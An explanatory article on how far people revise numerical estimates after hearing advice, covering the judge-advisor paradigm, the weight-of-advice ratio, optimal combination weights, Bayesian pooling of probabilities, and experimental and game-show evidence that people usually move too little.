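# Overcorrection and undercorrection when people revise estimates after expert advice

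## What counts as overcorrecting after advice?

People often hear someone else's estimate and revise their own before committing to it. They overcorrect if they change it more than the advice warrants, and undercorrect if they change it less. Psychologists study both mainly with numerical estimates, because they can then measure how much a person changed her estimate as well as whether she changed it.

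Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, an advisor says 200, and the guesser then revises the estimate to 130, 180 or 220. The numbers alone aren't enough to determine whether 130 is an undercorrection or 220 is an overcorrection, though both may look obvious.

In the standard experiment, a "judge" estimates a quantity, sees an "advisor's" estimate of the same quantity, then estimates again. Researchers call this the judge-advisor system, and it goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The advisor can be a person, a group or an algorithm, and in most studies the judge never meets them. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, describe a typical example from 2000, in which Yaniv and Kleinberger asked students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the discovery of the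 Dead Sea Scrolls. The students then saw another estimate for each date and answered again, with a small bonus for every answer that was more accurate than average.

To express how far a judge moved, researchers use a ratio that they credit to Harvey and Fischer's *Taking Advice* (1997):

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who stays at 100 has a weight of 0, and one who adopts the advisor's 200 has a weight of 1. A final estimate of 130 gives a weight of 0.3, 180 gives 0.8 and 220 gives 1.2. A judge who drops to 90 after the advice has a weight of −0.1.

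### Three meanings of overcorrection

The judge who ends on 220 has gone beyond the advisor's own number, so the weight she gives the advice exceeds 1. This is literally "overshooting", and it looks like a plain mistake. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016) see no reason why a judge should weigh advice at more than 100%, and suggest that doing so could even be called conceptually impossible.

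Going past the advice seems reasonable in some cases. Someone who knows that the advisor always guesses low has a good reason to do it, and so does someone with separate evidence pointing the same way. For example, two people might both start out thinking rain is as likely as not, then see unrelated pieces of evidence that move him to 60% and her to 70%. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief on new evidence, the two pieces of evidence together support about 78%. On hearing her estimate, he should therefore move from 60% to about 78%, a weight of advice of 1.8.

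Overweighting means giving advice more than its benchmark weight, the weight that minimizes expected error given how accurate the judge and advisor are and how correlated their errors are. A judge can overweight advice and still stop well short of the advisor's number.

Whether 180 is an overcorrection depends on how accurate the judge and the advisor are. If the advisor is one person who is as good at guessing coins as the judge, and their errors are independent, the best final answer is 150, midway between the judge's 100 and the advisor's 200, so 180 is too much. If the 200 is instead the average of guesses from four such people, each of the five guesses deserves a fifth of the weight, and the judge should settle on 180. (Løhre and Halkjelsvik use the same group of four to show that moving halfway to a group's average amounts to discounting it.) With nine such people, the best answer would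 be 190, and 180 would be too little. If the advisor is a poor guesser, even 130 can be too much. More generally, *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* shows in a theoretical analysis that a judge who could perceive the difference in ability without error would do better by weighting the two estimates accordingly than by averaging them or picking one.

The benchmark is expected error, so the actual number of coins in the jar does not determine whether a judge overcorrected. A judge who moved her estimate to 180 on the advice of someone equally accurate may find that the jar holds 185 coins. She was lucky, and the same policy would make her estimates less accurate over many jars.

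Real judges can also look deferential while moving too little. Häusser and colleagues had students estimate flight distances between European cities with help from an advisor. The students' first estimates were off by roughly 50%, and the advisor's by about 16%. On average, the students moved only halfway towards the advice, although copying it would have made them as accurate as the advisor.

Economists usually study stated probabilities and judge them against Bayes' rule. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave people two equally likely possibilities and one clue of known reliability. If the clue is right 55% of the time, the possibility it points to has a 55% probability. Anyone who answers 60% has treated the evidence as stronger than it is, an error called overinference. People made this error with weak clues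 and the opposite error with strong ones. Weight of advice can't be computed in this design because nobody offers a rival estimate, but the correct answer is known exactly because the experimenters set the clue's reliability.

Outside the laboratory, the strength of the evidence is usually unknown. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a test that does not require knowing it. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's stated probability, p. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when the person is sure either way. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, movement must on average equal the drop in uncertainty, and movement beyond that is called excess movement.

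In their example, an observer repeatedly estimates the probability that two fair coins, tossed one after the other, will both land heads. She begins at 25%, where her uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, she moves to 50%, and if the second then lands tails, she moves to 0%. Her squared changes, 1/16 and 1/4, add up to a movement of 5/16, which is more than her initial uncertainty even though every step was correct. The other three sequences give movements of 5/16, 1/16 and 1/16, and the average over all four is 3/16, as the rule requires.

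So one dramatic reversal is weak evidence of overcorrection. Stronger evidence requires excess movement across many forecasts or an extreme amount in one. A Bayesian starting from 50% has less than a 5% chance of accumulating movement above 2.69, more than ten times the initial uncertainty. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found 20% more movement than the drop in uncertainty could justify. Those forecasters were reacting to any information that reached them, so the figure does not isolate their response to advice.

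### Problems with the weight of advice

Most of the evidence on advice uses the weight of advice, which divides the change in a judge's estimate by the distance between the advice and the first estimate. When that distance is small, the ratio becomes erratic. If a judge moves from 100 to 105, the weight is 0.05 when the advice is 200 but 2.5 when the advice is 102. With advice of 102, a judge who moves from 100 to 99 has a weight of −0.5. If the advice equals the first estimate, the ratio is undefined.

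Løhre and Halkjelsvik ran into this problem in their study of a Norwegian television game show. Contestants estimated quantities such as how many metres a cow walks in a day, with up to about $10,000 at stake, and could ask family, celebrities or their hometown for another estimate. In three of 147 cases, the advice matched the contestant's first answer exactly, so the researchers had to exclude them.

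Advice close to a person's first estimate can also have an effect that the ratio does not measure. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, asked students for distances between European capitals and had a computer generate advice by adding or subtracting 5% to 75% of each student's first estimate. When the advice was closest, students ignored it about 80% of the time but became more confident in their answers, apparently because they took the near match as confirmation. Rounding may partly explain why they ignored the advice so often. Most people answer such questions in tens of kilometres, and a student who has said 200 and hears 210 has no round number in between.

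Averaging the weights can also hide what individual judges did. If ten judges all guess 100 and hear 200, and seven keep their guess while three adopt the advice, the mean weight is 0.3. That corresponds to a final estimate of 130, which none of them gave. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, use the same proportions to explain Soll and Larrick's 2009 observation that weights of advice tend to cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, found three-peaked distributions in each of the three studies they reanalysed, and noted that the zeros heavily influence the mean.

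If the advisor in the example is exactly as good as the judges, the best answer is 150. Seven judges have then undercorrected by 50 coins and three have overcorrected by 50 coins. Someone who reads only the mean of 0.3 would correctly conclude that the group takes too little advice on average, but would miss the three judges who took too much.

Not every dataset is such a mixture. Love and colleagues had 89 people judge the proportions of blue and orange in a display, with recommendations from a machine, over enough rounds to examine each person separately. Simple averaging was the most common pattern. They plotted how far each person moved against how far away the advice was, so that a steady averager appears as a sloping line, while someone who alternates between staying and adopting the advice appears as two separate lines. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) propose another remedy, estimating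 the weights by regression over many judgments instead of computing a separate ratio for each one.

### How often people pass the advice

Weights outside the range from 0 to 1 are rare. Løhre and Halkjelsvik put them at perhaps under 5% of cases, citing *Advice taking and decision-making*, an early review of the field by Bonaccio and Dalal (2006). That figure includes people who moved away from the advice. Schultze and colleagues also say less than 5%.

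Häusser and colleagues report somewhat more weights above 1, about 6% in earlier work and 8% (236 of 2,880) in their own. The 8% may overstate how many students went past the advice, because their version of the formula ignores direction. A student who says 400 km, hears 500 and drops to 280 has moved away from the advice but gets a weight of 1.2, the same as a student who goes up to 520. In the game show, where the formula accounted for direction, six of 144 weights were above 1 and four were below 0.

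On any of these counts, more than nine in ten revisions stop at the advisor's number or short of it, so people do not usually overshoot advice in the literal sense.

Little is known about the exceptions, partly because researchers tend to remove them. They usually reset weights above 1 to 1 and negative weights to 0, and the three research teams just mentioned who ran experiments or coded game-show answers all did some version of this. A judge who ended on 220 is then counted as ending on 200, so nobody can tell from the mean that anyone passed the advice. The practice is defensible, since some of the extreme values are presumably typing errors or the result of advice very close to the first estimate. But it also discards the cases that would show whether people who pass the advice have good reason to. In the game show, which offers only a hint, contestants whose revisions fell outside the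 range won two of those ten rounds, lost seven and tied one.

Overweighting is a separate question, because it can happen at any weight between 0 and 1. Here too, studies usually find that people move too little. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering more than 17,000 people. Løhre and Halkjelsvik give the resulting average weight as 0.39, whereas an independent and equally accurate advisor would deserve about 0.5. Psychologists call it egocentric discounting when people give advice less than its benchmark weight because they favour their own estimates.

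People therefore normally undershoot. Bailey and colleagues point to one likely condition for overcorrecting, which is inaccurate advice that people believe is good. A high average weight on advice is not enough to establish overcorrection. The game-show contestants gave advice an average weight of 0.58, slightly past the midpoint, though their advisors were about as accurate as they were. But splitting the difference every time would have improved their estimates by only about one percentage point of the response scale.

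## How far should an estimate move after advice?

Splitting the difference gives the smallest expected error only if the judge and the advisor are equally accurate. Otherwise, the right weight depends on how large each person's errors usually are and how strongly those errors are correlated. In 1969, Bates and Granger derived the formula for combining two forecasts of the same quantity. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang use it in *Too similar to combine?* (2023) to show that the best combination sometimes lies outside the range between the two forecasts, so a judge can be right to move beyond the advisor's estimate.

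### Deriving the benchmark weight

Suppose neither the judge nor the advisor tends to guess too high or too low overall. Across many jars of coins, the judge's errors have a standard deviation of s1 (roughly, their typical size), and the advisor's have one of s2. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if one person's error doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two errors always rise and fall together in proportion.

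A judge who gives the advice a weight of w ends up with (1 − w) of her own error plus w of the advisor's. Her average squared error is therefore:

(1 − w)²·s1² + w²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2

To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, take the derivative with respect to w and set it to zero. Rearranging gives the benchmark weight:

w = (s1² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

If the two people are equally accurate, the top of the fraction is half the bottom, so the weight is 0.5 at any correlation below 1. But a higher correlation reduces the benefit of averaging. If both people have a typical error of 10, averaging lowers the judge's typical error to 7.1 when their errors are independent, but only to 8.9 when they correlate at 0.6.

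Suppose that the judge's typical error is 10, the advisor's is 5, and the errors are independent. The weight on the advice is then 100/125, or 0.8, so a judge who estimated 100 and heard 200 should revise to 180. Her typical error falls to 4.5, which is better than the 5 she would get by copying the advisor, because her own estimate still adds information even though it is half as accurate.

By the same algebra, a weight that differs from the benchmark by d adds d² × (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2) to the average squared error. Overweighting advice therefore increases that error exactly as much as underweighting it by the same amount, and small deviations add little. For two independent people with typical errors of 10, a weight of either 0.3 or 0.7 gives the judge a typical error of 7.6, compared with 7.1 at the benchmark of 0.5. A judge who always used 0.39, the average weight in the meta-analysis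 by Bailey and colleagues, would have a typical error of 7.2. But if a group reaches that average because some members ignore the advice and the rest adopt it completely, every member still has a typical error of 10.

### When the judge should pass the advice

If the typical errors stay at 10 and 5 but correlate at 0.6, the benchmark becomes (100 − 30) / (125 − 60), or about 1.08. The judge who said 100 and heard 200 should now revise to about 208.

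This is easiest to understand when the correlation is 1. The judge's error is then always twice the advisor's and in the same direction. If the judge says 100 and the advisor says 200, the judge must be twice as far below the truth as the advisor, so the truth must be 300. The formula gives a weight of 2, which moves the judge's estimate from 100 to 300.

With a weaker correlation, the same reasoning holds on average. For every coin by which the advisor is off, the judge is off in the same direction by an average of r × s1/s2 coins. This average exceeds one exactly when r exceeds s2/s1, which is 0.5 in this example. When it does, the advisor's estimate tends to lie between the judge's estimate and the truth.

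At a correlation of exactly 0.5, the judge should adopt the advice in full. Radchenko and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which one forecast is the other with random noise added, as if the judge had heard the advisor's number and misremembered it. Her own estimate then contains no information that his lacks.

The table shows the judge's typical error under three policies, with s1 at 10 and s2 at 5 throughout.

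| Correlation of errors | Benchmark weight | Error if she averages | Error if she adopts the advice | Error at the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.08 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 4.96 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

When the two errors have a correlation of 0.6, moving an estimate past the advice is correct, but simply adopting the advice would do almost as well. The gain becomes substantial only when the errors are very closely correlated. Radchenko and colleagues think the most natural explanation for such cases in practice is that both forecasts are too low or too high together. For example, two people guessing the number of coins in a jar might both forget about the coins in the middle.

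The formula is symmetrical, so a judge can also be right to move away from advice. If her typical error is 5, the advisor's is 10 and the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the benchmark weight on the advice is −0.08.

However, these weights can change sharply with small differences in accuracy. If the errors correlate at 0.97 and the typical error is 10 for the judge and 9.5 for the advisor, the benchmark is 1.32. Swapping the two error figures changes it to −0.32. The judge would therefore have to know whose typical error was 5% smaller to know whether to move past the advice or away from it. Getting this wrong raises her typical error from about 9.5 to 10.3, whereas averaging the two estimates would give 9.7.

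### Averaging, choosing and weighting

People rarely calculate a weight. They often keep their own number, take the advisor's or average the two. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, by Bednarik and Schultze, compares these habits with an attempt to weight the estimates by accuracy. It assumes that both people's errors are independent and centred on the truth, which reduces the benchmark to s1² / (s1² + s2²).

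If a judge knows how accurate both people are but can only average the two estimates or choose one, averaging is more accurate unless one person's error variance (the squared standard deviation) is more than three times the other's. Averaging leaves a variance of (s1² + s2²)/4, which is 1 when the two variances are 1 and 3, the same as the better person's variance. Choosing is therefore more accurate only when one person's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the other's. The ratio is 2 when the judge's typical error is 10 and the advisor's is 5, so adopting the advice beats averaging even in the top row of the table.

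Judges don't know these figures, so Bednarik and Schultze let the judge misperceive the ratio of the two variances. Weighting can still beat averaging when the real difference is fairly large. For example, it does so if the judge's error is 50% larger than the advisor's and she over- or underestimates the difference by 50%. A misperception does more harm when the judge and advisor are about equally accurate. Suppose both have a typical error of 10, but the judge believes her variance is only a third of the advisor's. She gives the advice a weight of 0.25 and ends with a typical error of 7.9, against 7.1 from plain averaging.

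Choosing one estimate beats weighting both only in the unusual case where the advisor is much better and the judge sees that he is better but badly underestimates by how much. Suppose the judge's typical error is 10 and the advisor's is 5, so her variance is four times his. If she thinks it is only a third larger, she will give his advice a weight of 0.57. Her typical error will then be 5.2, slightly worse than the 5 she would get by deferring completely. Usually choosing is riskier than weighting, because a judge who picks the wrong person gets no benefit from the better estimate.

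In 2009, Soll and Larrick recommended averaging by default and choosing one estimate when the difference in ability is large and easy to see. Bednarik and Schultze find that weighting beats this policy in a wide range of situations, mainly because a judge who exaggerates a difference will choose when she should have averaged. Their result is theoretical and depends on independent errors. Soll and Larrick allowed for shared errors and found that a shared bias makes choosing more attractive. This is because averaging gets steadily worse as the correlation rises, as the lower rows of the table show for errors of 10 and 5.

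### Advice from groups and to groups

In the earlier example of advice averaged from four people, each equally accurate, independent guesser got equal weight. The same rule applies when the judge is a group. If the judge's first estimate averages g people's guesses and the advice averages k people's, the benchmark weight on the advice is k / (g + k). A pair advised by one outsider should therefore give the advice a weight of 1/3.

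Minson and Mueller reported in 2012 that pairs gave outside advice less weight than individuals did, which could suggest that collaborating makes people closed-minded. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2013), in *Groups Weight Outside Information Less Than Individuals Do Because They Should*, answered that a pair has good reason to move less because its first estimate already contains two opinions. In their reanalysis, judges seemed to recognise that their own pooled estimate was more reliable, but mistakenly gave no extra weight to advice that came from a pair.

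If a pair and an outside advisor all have equal say, the advice gets a weight of 1/3. That is too little when the partners' errors are more closely correlated with each other than with the advisor's. If one partner simply agrees with whatever the other says, the pair is effectively one person, and the advice deserves a weight of 1/2. If the partners' errors correlate at 0.5 and the advisor's are independent of both, the benchmark is 0.43. When all three people share the same bias to the same degree, equal say is still the best rule, although their combined estimate will also be biased.

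### Combining probabilities

Two people start by thinking that a claim is as likely to be true as false. Each then sees separate evidence and arrives at 70%. If they average their estimates, they stay at 70%, as if the second person's evidence were worthless. Under Bayes' rule, they multiply their odds of 7 to 3 together, which gives 49 to 9, or about 84%.

This is because each person's 70% is already a compromise between their evidence and a starting point of 50%. Once they pool their two pieces of evidence, the starting point should have less influence than either of them gave it.

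The best revised estimate of a quantity can also lie beyond the adviser's estimate. Suppose a woman and her adviser are estimating the number of coins in a jar. Both know that such jars hold 100 coins on average, give or take 20, and each has a private measurement that is typically off by 20. Each should report a number halfway between 100 and their measurement. If she measured 140 and he measured 160, she reports 120 and he reports 130. The best estimate from all this information is the average of 100, 140 and 160, or about 133, which is higher than his number. The formula for the benchmark weight does not cover this case, because it assumes that the estimates are not already pulled towards a common starting point.

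Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a general rule of this kind for credences, the philosophers' word for degrees of belief. If one person's credence in a claim is p and another's is q, both should move to:

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This is the same as multiplying the odds. It matches Bayes' rule exactly if the judge thinks the other person's chance of reporting q is proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false, with the same constant in both cases.

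In the leading example from Easwaran and colleagues, a doctor is 97% confident in a drug dose and learns that an equally good colleague, working independently, is 96% confident in the same dose. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence even though the colleague agrees. Multiplying the odds, about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, raises it to 99.9%. Easwaran and colleagues use the term "synergy" for results like this, where the new confidence level lies outside the range of the original ones.

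The rule also means that two people who treat each other as equals need not meet halfway. If one is at 40% and the other at 90%, both should end at about 86%. The first has then given the other's opinion a weight of roughly 0.9, while the second has given the first's a weight of roughly 0.1. Under this rule, an estimate of 50% counts as no evidence either way, so someone at 50% should adopt the other person's estimate, and the other person should not move.

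### What counts as separate evidence

Multiplying two people's odds is reliable only to the extent that they know different things. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends planning a beach day in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. If all three put the chance of sun at 80% because they know the local climate, they learn nothing from one another and should stay at 80%. Multiplying their odds without adjustment would raise the estimate to 98%.

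People who combine their estimates should count the knowledge they share only once. If two people started from the same odds, they should multiply their current odds together and divide by the starting odds. For example, if two friends both start at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) and each moves to 90% (9 to 1) after seeing a separate forecast, their combined odds are 9 × 9 / 4, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%.

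Conversation creates a similar problem. Suppose two people are each at 60%, talk to each other, and both move to 69%. A third person, at 80%, then hears 69% from each of them. If she multiplies all the odds, she reaches 95%, as though four people had told her 60%. The right answer is 90%, because the advice reflects only two original opinions. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this by raising each adviser's odds to a power, here 1/2. They say they have no simple formula for correlated opinions in general, and leave this as an open question.

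Sometimes the evidence limits how far agreement should move an estimate. Suppose two people draw a coin that is either fair or lands heads two times in three, and each has separate information about which kind it is. Both put the chance of heads at 60%. Multiplying their odds gives 69%, which can't be right because neither type of coin lands heads that often. They should combine their opinions about which coin they hold, then use the result to calculate the chance of heads, which is about 62%.

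The rule is therefore a shortcut, as its inventors say, and full Bayesian updating remains the standard. But later work has strengthened the case for the rule. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on Dietrich's result that, for opinions about objective chance, multiplying in this way effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

### People miss the force of agreement

The effect is much larger for rare events. Piccione and Rubinstein (2026), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe a genetic trait found in 1% of newborns and two independent tests for it. The trait is present in 70% of babies who test positive on the first test and 20% of those who test positive on the second. A baby who tests positive on both has a 98.3% chance of having the trait.

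The second test raised the probability from 1% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by almost 25, even though the test looks discouraging. The same factor would raise the odds for a baby already at 70% from 7 to 3 to about 58 to 1.

A judge who knew only the first result would estimate 70%. If an advisor who knew only the second result then told her 20%, she would be right to raise her estimate to 98%. Her weight of advice would be about −0.57, and an experimenter who looked only at the numbers would conclude that she had unreasonably moved away from good advice.

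Piccione and Rubinstein put versions of the problem to students in New York and at the University of East Anglia, describing the trait as affecting "a very small proportion" instead of giving a figure. Across three versions with 91 to 97 students each, between 1% and 3% answered correctly. About 60% used a simple formula, such as averaging the two percentages, taking the larger or multiplying them together. Only about 20% gave an answer above the larger percentage, so most students did not see that two positive tests should raise the estimate above either percentage.

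Some of that 20% may have been right by accident. In another version, the trait affected 20% of newborns, so the second test added no information and the correct answer was 70%. Still, 16% of the students went above 70%, almost as many as when going higher was correct. They may have assumed that two positive results must justify a higher estimate than one, without checking what each result added.

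The students had no financial incentive to answer correctly, and they were combining test results rather than revising their own opinions. Still, the survey shows that undercorrection need not come from stubbornness, because most students gave an answer no higher than the larger percentage even though none had a first estimate to defend.

### When the judge does not know the inputs

All these benchmarks are hard to apply because a judge rarely knows s1, s2 or r. She may have a vague sense that the advisor is more accurate, but she almost never knows how strongly their errors are correlated.

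Professional forecasters have the same difficulty even though they can consult long records of past errors. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that, in theory, optimal weights should never do worse than the best single forecast. But forecasters have to estimate the weights, and *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* reports that weights meant to allow for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly, partly because they are unstable. Simple averages often beat "optimal" ones, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. The problem may be partly fixable, since *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) finds that optimal weights become competitive again after a correction for serial dependence, the tendency of one period's errors to carry over into the next. The correction requires a series of past errors, which someone guessing the number of coins in a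 jar does not have.

When nothing indicates who is better, a judge with a single advisor can sensibly start by averaging their two estimates. If one of them is clearly more able, the judge should give that person's estimate more weight, even if she can only guess how much more. Bednarik and Schultze note that this is safer with one advisor than with many, because the judge has only one ratio to get wrong.

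Moving an estimate past the advice needs a more specific reason, such as knowing that both people have missed the same thing. Forecasters usually forbid weights outside the range from 0 to 1, and *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) shows that, in a simple case, this amounts to treating the forecasts as less correlated than they appear. The restriction guards against reading too much into a correlation, but it can be too strict. Using a European Central Bank survey of forecasters, Radchenko and colleagues tuned the lower limit instead of fixing it at zero, and improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment.

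When the estimate is a probability, the judge first has to ask what the advisor knows that she does not. Two people who both say 70% after reading the same report should stay near 70%, but if their evidence is entirely separate, they should move to 84%. If she thinks about half of his evidence is new to her, she can give his odds half weight in Easwaran and colleagues' formula and arrive at 78%. The half weight is a guess, but averaging also relies on a guess that his agreement adds nothing.

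## Do people usually move too little?

In most experiments, people move too little. The average weight of advice in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues is 0.39, which means that people move 39% of the way toward the advice on average. They should move halfway when the advisor is independent and as accurate as they are. Few people move close to 39%, however. Many ignore the advice, many move about halfway, and a few adopt it outright. Psychologists disagree about why so many people don't move at all.

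### The average across 129 datasets

The meta-analysis combines 346 results from 53 articles, which contain 129 separate datasets and cover 17,296 people. This is enough data to estimate the average fairly precisely, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42.

Individual results vary far more than that. Chance differences between samples account for less than 1% of the variation, so nearly all of it comes from real differences between experiments, or between conditions within an experiment. If the results follow a bell curve, the variances Bailey and colleagues report imply that the average weight is between about 0.07 and 0.71 in 95% of conditions, and above 0.5 in about a quarter of them.

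The best predictor of the weight was what the judges had heard about the advisor. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The difference between poor and neutral is less certain, because it only narrowly reached statistical significance in one analysis. Bailey and colleagues treat those two groups as equal when they interpret their results, and conclude that people treat an unknown advisor much like a bad one.

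The type of question also mattered when the description was neutral. People moved 35% of the way to the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. The judges' age, their gender and the individualism of their country made no detectable difference. The number of advisors and whether judges could choose to receive advice also made no detectable difference, but only about one study in twenty examined either of these. The age result is limited too, because only one study included people over 65. In that study, the older group gave advice a weight of 0.58 and the students gave it 0.43.

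When Bailey and colleagues analysed the actual accuracy of advice alone, it predicted how much people used the advice. They left it out of their combined analysis because they could code it for only 35% of the results. This omission weakens their claim that perceived accuracy independently predicts use and actual accuracy does not.

Bailey and colleagues suggest that egocentric discounting may be less pervasive than researchers have thought, but the 48% weight for good advisors is still below the 50% that an equally accurate advisor should get, and a more accurate advisor should get more. If the errors are independent, 48% is the right weight for an advisor whose typical error is 4% larger than the judge's. An expert whose typical error is half the judge's should get 80%, as in the earlier example. Some of the studies instead suggested quality by describing the advice as an average of several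 people's estimates. An average of four independent estimates from people as accurate as the judge should also get 80%.

The true averages may be a little lower than the published ones. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights are missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduces the three averages to 0.29, 0.36 and 0.41.

### An early experiment

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) used much the same design as Yaniv and Kleinberger's study of historical dates. In the first experiment, 30 students in Jerusalem dated 15 events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, before and after seeing an advisor's answer. A computer drew each piece of advice at random from 50 answers other students had given earlier, so the advice was as good and as varied as what the students might have heard from classmates. Nobody told the students the correct dates.

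The students' first answers were wrong by 56 years on average and the advisors' by 50, but the students gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27. Of the 30 students, 28 gave it an average weight below 0.5. Yaniv also calculated the weight that would have brought each answer closest to the truth, which averaged 0.44. This is only a rough benchmark, because calculating it requires the correct dates, which the students could not have known.

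The advice helped anyway, reducing the average error to 45 years. If the students had given every piece of advice 0.17 more weight, the difference between 0.27 and 0.44, their errors would have fallen by only another one to three years, so most of the benefit came from using the advice at all. This fits the benchmark's algebra, in which moderate departures from the best weight add little error.

Yaniv then divided the students into a more accurate and a less accurate half. The more accurate half gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half 0.33. So the students had some sense of how much they knew, but both groups moved too little. The less accurate half were off by an average of 66 years, considerably more than their advisors, so they should have given the advice more than half the weight.

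### Declining, adopting and compromising

Most people don't make the cautious adjustment that an average of 0.27 or 0.39 suggests. Soll and Larrick (2009) described two basic strategies, choosing one of the two estimates and averaging them. Løhre and Halkjelsvik report that, across their study and three others, people kept their first estimate 25% to 60% of the time and fully adopted the advice 2% to 13% of the time. In Soll and Larrick's data, people moved roughly halfway in 17% to 25% of cases.

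Himmelstein (2022) turned this into a two-step model. The judge first quickly decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only a judge who compromises takes the second, more effortful step of deciding how far to move. The average weight on advice is then the share of judges who adopt it, plus the share who compromise multiplied by the average weight those compromisers give it.

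Suppose that 35% of judges decline the advice, 10% adopt it and 55% compromise. For the overall average to be 0.39, those who compromise must move 53% of the way to the advice on average. In this example, the judges who revise give the advice, on average, at least as much weight as an equal's advice deserves, and the group seems cautious only because the others don't revise. Correcting this would require those others to take advice more often. Telling everyone to move further would make some judges overshoot the benchmark.

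*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, is the largest application of the model so far, covering more than 100,000 revisions from 49 experiments. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. In some experiments, however, people declined the advice more often than they compromised. Compromise here includes any weight on the advice strictly between 0 and 1, so a judge who moves only 5% of the way towards it counts as compromising.

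How people enter their answers also affects these counts. In Love and colleagues' experiment on blue and orange displays, 26% of weights fell outside the range from 0 to 1, compared with the usual figure of under 5%. People answered with a slider, and a small slip of the mouse can put someone past a recommendation that is close to their first answer. Accurate recommendations were usually close to the person's own answer and, consistent with this explanation, weights above 1 were about twice as common with accurate recommendations as with poor ones. Resetting the out-of-range weights to 0 or 1 created most of the peaks at those two points. The peaks in Soll and Larrick's data are more credible, because only 4.6% of their weights fell outside the range.

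### Does distant advice count for less?

Yaniv expected people to give less weight to advice far from their own estimate. In his second study, 48 students saw advice that differed from their first answer by an average of 24, 50 or 94 years. Among the more knowledgeable half, the weight fell from 0.33 to 0.27 and then 0.17 as the distance grew. The less knowledgeable half showed no such decline, with weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49.

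Schultze and colleagues objected that three broad categories can't reveal what happens to very close advice. They tested 15 distances between the advice and the first estimate, and found that the weight rises steeply at first, because people often ignore advice that nearly matches their own answer, and then declines slowly. The pattern appeared when people estimated distances between capitals and again when they estimated the calories in foods. Although the weight fell at long distances, people still moved more kilometres the further away the advice was, up to the largest gap in the first experiment, 75% of the first estimate. This counts against social judgment theory, an account of attitude change that Yaniv had drawn on. The theory predicts that people will eventually move less as a message becomes more extreme.

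Other studies have found different results. Love and colleagues cite one in which distant advice received more weight and another in which distance made no difference. In their own experiment, they tested whether each person's behaviour was best described by a weight that rose with distance, fell with distance or stayed the same, separately for two phases in which the recommendations were accurate. A constant weight fit best for 77 of the 89 people in at least one phase, and for 36 in both. Nobody gave distant advice less weight in both phases. These people made the same kind of judgment about a hundred times and saw the correct answer each time, so they could settle into a routine, whereas Yaniv's students faced a new question each time and never learned the answers.

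Whether discounting distant advice is a mistake depends on how people's errors are distributed. If errors follow a bell curve, the benchmark weight is the same however far the advice is from the person's own estimate. But if people occasionally make huge errors, a large gap suggests that one of the two estimates is badly wrong, and someone who knows the subject well can reasonably suspect the other person's. That would at least partly justify the behaviour of Yaniv's more knowledgeable students.

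Many distance experiments show how people respond to distance but can't show that they move too little, because the researchers invented the advice. In Yaniv's third study and in the experiments by Schultze and colleagues, a computer generated the advice by adding an amount to the judge's own estimate or subtracting one from it. Such advice contains no information about the truth, so judges would minimize their error by giving it no weight. In Yaniv's study, the advice barely reduced the average error, from 66 to 63 years. The participants had good reason to use it, though, because they believed it came from real people.

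### Quiz contestants and students in two countries

Most participants in this research are students with little at stake. Contestants on the Norwegian game show had far more to win, and the average weight they placed on advice was 0.58. They fully adopted it 22% of the time and rejected it only 12% of the time, roughly the reverse of the laboratory pattern.

There is little evidence that the prize money explains the high average weight of 0.58. Løhre and Halkjelsvik found that contestants saved their advice for the expensive later rounds, but the amount at stake in the final round was unrelated to how much weight they gave the advice. Choosing when to ask for help doesn't explain the high average either. The weight was 0.54 in the first five rounds, when contestants could save advice for questions they found hard, and 0.59 in the final round, when most were using up what remained. The uncertainty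 of the questions may matter more. Nobody can know how many balloons a spiky bowling ball will burst, and 0.58 is close to the 55% that Bailey and colleagues found for uncertain questions with a neutrally described advisor.

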